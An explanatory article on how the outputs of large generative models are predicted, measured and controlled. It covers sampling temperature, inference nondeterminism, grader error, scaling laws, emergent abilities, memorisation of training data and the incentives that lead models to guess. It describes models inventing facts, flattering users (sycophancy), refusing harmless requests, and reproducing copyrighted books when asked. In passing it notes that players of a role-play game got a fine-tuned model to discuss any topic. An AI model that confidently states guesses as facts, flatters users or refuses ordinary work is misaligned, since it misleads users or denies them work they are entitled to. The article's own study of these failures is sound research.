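# Predicting, interpreting and controlling the outputs of large generative models

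## How a generative model produces an output, and what counts as unwanted

A large generative model is a neural network that learns patterns from a large body of text, images, audio or video and then produces new material of the same kind. The best known are language models, which write text and code and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers can forecast fairly well how a bigger model will perform on average, but often cannot say in advance what a given model will write. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this combination when GPT-3 was still among the leading models, and noted that outputs are hard to predict even when the model and input are fixed.

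Unwanted outputs can be dangerous, false, or merely annoying. Researchers try to forecast how often they will appear, trace them to a model's internal workings, and make them rarer. All of this work depends on how a model generates text. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate step picks one.

### From a prompt to the next token

When a customer types "refund order please" into a shop's support system, a program called a tokenizer splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can read or write, and typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

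Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the list, partly through attention, which mixes in information from earlier positions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through one attention step for this message, in which the position of "please" takes 44% of its new content from "order", 31% from "refund" and 25% from itself. Researchers call the list at one layer and one token an activation, and most attempts to read or steer a model work on activations.

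After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the final position with a learned list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that is not part of the model. A high temperature shrinks the differences between scores, and a low one enlarges them.

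Hydari and Iqbal treat a support system's possible next steps as tokens and give each a score. This example uses three: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a human and −1.0 for denying the request. At $T = 1$, the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 0.37, which add up to 16.41, so the probability of denial is 0.37/16.41, or 2.2%. Setting $T = 2$ halves each score before exponentiation, which changes the exponentials to 3.49, 1.96 and 0.61 and raises the probability of denial to 10.0%.

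| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Pass to a human | 1.35 | 23.5% | 32.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 2.2% | 10.0% |

If the refund is valid and a denial is unwanted, doubling the temperature has made the failure more than four times as likely without changing the model. At $T = 0.5$, the chance of a denial falls to about one in 1,200. It stays above zero at every positive temperature because an exponential is always positive.

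Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens in other ways. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.95, top-p sampling excludes the denial at $T = 1$, because the other two options already total 97.8%, but keeps it at $T = 2$, because they total only 90.0%.

Sampling uses a pseudo-random number to select one token in proportion to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. An early draw therefore shifts every later probability, and in a system that can call other programs it may trigger a different action. There are also far too many possible continuations for anyone to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens.

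Outside users cannot always change these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three settings, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. An operator can remove this variation by fixing the seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random generator, or by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Software usually switches to greedy decoding when a user sets the temperature to zero, because the sampling formula would otherwise divide by zero. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time a prompt is run, but in practice it often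 does not.

The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

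Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Researchers disagreed about why the order varies between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics chip (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab quoted that explanation and rejected it, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical bits every time. The order varies because the batch size does. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums to suit the batch size, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. When the lab forced a fixed order at every batch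 size, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Such tiny errors change the top token only when the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 predictions from a small Qwen model with each input run alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of predictions where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

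That looks negligible, but a long answer passes through many near-ties and one flip can redirect everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on the AIME 2024 competition problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers the deviation was zero. (The test has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three of them.)

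Engineers have since greatly reduced the extra computing time needed for repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, within weeks. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens in a fast first pass, then checks them and rolls back any that fail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-independent arithmetic into both training and serving, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that server load alone changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems when its deterministic mode was off. Their system prevents this at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of the two serving programs they tested. Image generators have the same problem,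 but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent fix that has been evaluated for them.

Repeatability lets an investigator replay a failure, but it does not make the failure less likely across different prompts. A deterministic model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt will give the same answer every time it receives that prompt.

### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the true next tokens slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including the abuse, errors and private details in its data.

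Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or on rewards. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

Nobody can write an ideal answer for every prompt, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. It typically learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then favours whatever scores highest, including any quirk that happens to raise the score.

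A system prompt is text that the company running a service places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only orders and refunds. It shifts the model's output probabilities only because it is part of the text from which the model computes them, and it does not change the model's weights.

Giving a model a narrow task does not remove its other abilities. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any topic.

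### Kinds of unwanted output

People complain about quite different things under this heading:

- Harmful instructions, such as working directions for a weapon, a cyberattack or a fraud.
- Abuse: insults, threats, or sexual content that the reader did not ask for.
- False statements, from a wrong date to an invented court case. The usual name is hallucination.
- Private or copyrighted text that the model reproduces from its training data.
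- Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The model endorses a user's mistake or praises weak work.
- Odd habits, such as one pet phrase in every answer or a change of language in mid-sentence.
- False refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a piece of software.

Few kinds of output are unwanted everywhere. A novelist may ask for a threatening letter that a bank would never allow in its customer chat. A user may want a song's full lyrics, while the rights holder objects and the company running the model carries the legal risk. Laws also differ by country. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but mostly lawful speech in the United States.

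A single sentence from the user can determine whether an output is unwanted. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a small Gemini model for the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0.8 it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs, which is a good answer. They then began the prompt with a statement that the user dislikes that album, which made the same answer a failure. The model stopped giving that answer at temperature 0.8 but still gave it in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures.

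### Measuring how often a model fails

After defining what counts as a failure, researchers run the same prompt $N$ times, have a grader (a person or another model) label each answer, and divide the number of failures by $N$. The result estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt is a failure.

Many safety tests have sampled only one answer per request ($N = 1$). Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A grader labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Labels were least consistent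 for requests for copyrighted text and most consistent for requests about self-harm. These models are small and old by late 2026, and the percentages may well differ for larger ones.

The grader in that experiment was itself a language model, as is common with this many answers (70,080). When Larsen replaced one grader with another, the share of requests with inconsistent labels for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 27.3%, though the answers were the same. The two graders agreed on 89.1% of labels, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because most answers were plain refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

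The labelling rule can matter as much as the grader. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also asked their Gemini model to classify a borrower whose debt payments came to 40% of income, which their stated rules made a medium risk. Under one wording of the prompt, the model opened some answers with "High risk" and corrected this further down. Scoring only the first label counts these answers as errors, while scoring the whole answer gives 100% accuracy. The right rule depends on how the output will be used. For example, a bank's software that reads only the first line would treat the borrower as high-risk.

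Grader errors do the most damage when failures are rare. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures ($s$) and wrongly flags 2% of good answers ($f$). A true failure rate of 50% is then measured as 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. If $s$ and $f$ are known from a hand-checked sample, the true rate $p$ can be recovered from the measured rate $m$ as $p = (m - f)/(s - f)$. But at a true rate of one in 100,000, the measured rate is 2.001%, against 2.000% for a model that never fails, and no realistic hand-check could measure $f$ precisely enough to tell the two apart.

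Even with a perfect grader, it takes many answers to show that failures are rare. If a model has no failures in a hundred runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

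## Why training loss is predictable and abilities often are not

Measuring a failure rate requires a finished model, but a developer deciding whether to train a larger model can only measure smaller ones and extrapolate. Extrapolation works very well for the average training loss but often fails for particular abilities. Ganguli and colleagues made this contrast their thesis in 2022 and compared it to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a whole season.

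### What the loss measures and how it falls

The loss for one prediction in pretraining is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a very large body of text. An average loss of 2.2 means the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 11%.

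The most widely used law, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also adopt, relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants to a set of small training runs. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a developer enlarges the model but not the data, the last term stays the same and soon limits how much the loss can fall.

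Training takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). When a developer splits a budget of $C$ FLOPs optimally between model size and data, the reducible part of the loss, $L - E$, falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and a hundred times halves it.

The open-source project Marin tested such a forecast in 2026 with Delphi, a suite of language models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, the team registered a prediction of its final loss. Making the prediction took 300 times less compute than the training run, and the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller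 models.

Badly tuned runs can hide a scaling law, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to tiny models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With four combinations per size, they could see no law. With 64, they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256.

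Scaling laws also become less reliable further from the data used to fit them. When the same team fitted several laws to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of $E$. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of compute used for the fit.

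### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Three-digit addition was one of the first examples of an ability that improved unexpectedly as models grew. Ganguli and colleagues noted that every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Google's code-writing models barely improved as their size increased a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% of programming problems to 13% when the model roughly doubled to 138 billion parameters.

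Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. These are some of the points at which they placed the jump:

| Test | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
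| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

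GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, the task in the last row, even at its largest size. This misled its developers into suspecting that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. PaLM later scored above chance with more scale and no major change to either.

If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, tests on smaller models would give no warning of it, so the explanation of these jumps matters for safety as well as planning.

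### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness with which abilities seem to appear comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a test counts an answer only if all 10 of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$.

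| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The middle column looks like a sudden ability and the right-hand column like steady progress, though both describe the same three models. (Tokens are not really independent, as the paper concedes, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

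A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family many more multiplication and addition problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also got smooth curves on both tasks when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers.

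They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of its emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other gives full marks if the model's top choice among several options is correct and none otherwise.

This explanation is convincing for tasks with long answers and all-or-nothing marking, such as arithmetic. It also suggests a remedy, forecasting per-token accuracy and calculating the final score from that. The jump still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that is 80% correct is of little use to someone who wants working code.

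Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier and called it incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. This fits the metric explanation, but it did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

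### Cases that the metric does not explain

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. They also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct option 2% probability and the most tempting wrong option 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model may give them 4% and 5%, which improves the loss but makes the answer wrong.

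*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how scoring methods weaken the correlation between performance and training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 work, did not restore the correlation.

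Some tests show no progress at all until the loss is low enough. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training on 12 tests. Eight improved from the start. The other four, which included MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability of the correct answer was flat above that threshold as well, so all-or-nothing marking cannot be the whole story. (The value 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and the text, and would differ for other models.)

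Jumps in ability also come from luck in training. Training starts from random weights, and developers normally train a large model only once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) imitated repeated training in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They made 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, reset the final layers of each at random, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mix reached the higher-scoring group every time.

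The two groups were still distinct when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so each copy really did either acquire the skill or fail to. The chance of acquiring it rose gradually with scale. A developer who trains one model per size sees a sudden jump when one model happens to acquire the skill after a smaller one did not. These models were small and partly reset, and nobody has the budget to train a leading model 80 times to check for the same pattern.

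### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier, optimistic study to check whether the disputed jumps were rare exceptions. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple law to fit. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

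Their second finding is that the choice of validation data, the text on which researchers measure a model's loss, can change which models seem to improve sooner. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

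Predictability also depends on the details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one project but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Since all the data came from these two projects, the 39% figure may not be typical of other tasks and training recipes.

The reversal on CoQA involves models with different training data, and loss is least useful as a guide when comparing such models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training) to see what alters the relation between general loss and loss on test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially, but changing the tokenizer or optimiser, or switching to a very different architecture, had little effect. However, they measured loss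 on the correct answers, which leaves out the wrong options that make accuracy erratic. Du and colleagues measured test scores and found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, provided the data, tokenizer and architecture were fixed.

When the data is held constant, the model with the lower loss will probably be more able overall, so loss is a good way to rank models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues use this in their method for running experiments with little compute. They tested the method on the question of where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer (the standard language-model architecture), which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Experiments on models of up to 134 million parameters pointed to the accepted answer, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. They warn that the method does not work for choosing between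 training datasets.

Ranking models is much easier than forecasting their scores, however. Two models with equal loss can be equally good at arithmetic even if nobody knew beforehand at what loss that ability would appear. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that most of the irregular tasks followed no predictable law even when the training and validation data stayed the same.

### What a developer can extrapolate before a larger run

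Benchmark scores are fairly predictable when smaller models already do better than chance and the larger run uses the same recipe. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a direct law for accuracy $Q$, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For example, if a model scores 30% and $\alpha$ is 0.2, ten times the compute should raise its score to 47%. For compute budgets up to 6.7 times larger than any used to fit the law, the average error was 2 percentage points on 12 benchmarks, and the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. This is far more encouraging than the 39%, but the conditions made prediction easier, because the team trained all the models itself, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed, and excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

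No single curve fits every task, because scores on some tasks level off or fall with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore predicts scores with a neural network trained on the score histories of open models, which is more flexible than a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve.

Neither approach helps much when every small model scores zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the test easier. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or add a stronger model's next-token scores to the model's own. They then fit one curve relating performance to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict performance with no help. Without help, the Delphi models stay near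 zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%.

This method used models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model, and came within 3 points of the true 25.9%. The prediction from a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. This is the best answer so far to the problem of sudden abilities, but it needs a reference solution or a stronger model that can do the task, and a developer worried about a dangerous ability may have neither. It was also tested only on maths and exam questions.

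Fine-tuning after pretraining complicates forecasts based on compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used some 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models predicted those of later models well. In mathematics, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so a forecast from older models would have been too low.

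There is less evidence on unwanted behaviour. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs each and found that a smooth average can hide diverging results across groups of test questions. Risky behaviours connected with capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not. Developers may be able to use such trends to decide what to watch for in the next model, but forecasting how often a finished model will misbehave requires other methods.

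All of these forecasts also require someone to write a test for the ability in question. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by having language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. They believed that language models should never be used for this task, but chose it because a general-purpose model can gain such abilities as it grows without its makers ever testing for them.

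## How training data and rewards create unwanted habits

Models also pick up unintended habits, often from training that worked as designed. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, including parts its developers don't want it to copy. It also leads the model to guess at facts it had no chance to learn, and most tests then give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know". Fine-tuning adds rewards, which can favour behaviour their designers didn't intend.

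### Imitating the data

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose an insult comes next in 3% of forum threads like the one in the prompt. If the model gives insults a probability of $q$, its average loss on the choice between an insult and any other reply is

$$-0.03 \ln q - 0.97 \ln(1 - q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.03$. A model that rated insults as less likely would be more pleasant, but it would predict the forum less well, and further pretraining would push $q$ back up.

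Models learn factual mistakes from their training data in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite several demonstrations of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and add that fine-tuning reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

At the extreme, a model memorises a passage and reproduces it word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and reports that repetition in the data makes memorisation more likely. Memorisation is hard to measure because models also write predictable text that they have never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as it did for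 passages in the training data. Many short matches are therefore not evidence of memorisation.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models copy their training data when nobody is trying to make them. They gave several kinds of input to three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, sampled 10,000 outputs for each kind, and searched the models' full training data for matches. They counted copied passages of at least 50 tokens, which OLMo 2 almost never produced by chance. The ranges cover four combinations of model and data.

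| Input | Outputs with at least 50 copied tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence that resembles the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of what the models copied without a prompt was boilerplate such as licences and code. The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3, and 72 of the 100 matches the team inspected for that model were code or coding exercises. Two of the models also reproduced passages that occur only once in the data, so repetition does not explain all of the copying.

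Everyday prompts rarely led to copying, but a user who repeats a prompt is more likely to get copied text at least once. For 3.3–7.2% of those prompts, at least one of ten outputs contained a long copied passage. All three models are base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned into assistants, so the rates for a chatbot could be higher or lower.

Some models have memorised whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books and a few in full, though the amount varied widely by book and model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial models that complied with a plain request reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel. Most of the study's experiments yielded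 10% of a book or less.

### Why a model states facts it never learned

Bad data cannot explain every false statement a model makes. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if the training data contained no errors, because no pattern in the data predicts an arbitrary person's birthday. Spelling, by contrast, follows rules that recur in millions of documents.

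Their proof links generating text to a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Mix true statements from the source of the training data with an equal number of random plausible falsehoods. A pretrained model can sort them by probability: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods, and reject it otherwise. If this test gets a share $c$ of the mixture wrong, the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

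$$\text{err} \ge 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of the model's outputs that pass the threshold and the share of training text that does. A model with a small gap is calibrated in a weak sense. Pretraining keeps the gap small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

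The factor of 2 arises in both ways the test can fail. A falsehood that the test wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as much. The test can also reject true statements, whose share of the training data is twice their share of the mixture. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output that falls below the threshold is about the same as in the training data. True statements below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold is false.

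Suppose a model has learned nothing about people's birthdays and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the test's threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the test rejects them all and is wrong about the true dates, which make up half of the mixture. With $c = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives the model an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

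Real models know some birthdays, and a further theorem estimates how many they do not know. It builds on an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample made up of things seen only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people the model has never met in its data. A calibrated model will still supply dates for them about as often as the source does. With $s$ for the share of facts seen once and $N$ for the number of training examples, the full bound is

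$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

This lower bound on the error rate holds with a probability of at least 99%. For $s = 20\%$, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. By contrast, models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because those facts appear many times in the training data.

Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning can make a model behave more like this program, so we still need to explain why chatbots guess.

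### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring for models' habit of guessing. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, a guess earns $p$ points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with $p = 1/365$, therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

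If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess is worth

$$p - L(1 - p)$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, is above $L/(1 + L)$, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
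|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its grading instructions may score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

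The revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), shows that penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA test. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and became the more accurate of the two.

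Accuracy scores also discourage developers from adopting fixes. The same team had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. But with a penalty of 1 per error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The team therefore wants mainstream benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question.

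### Objections and current error rates

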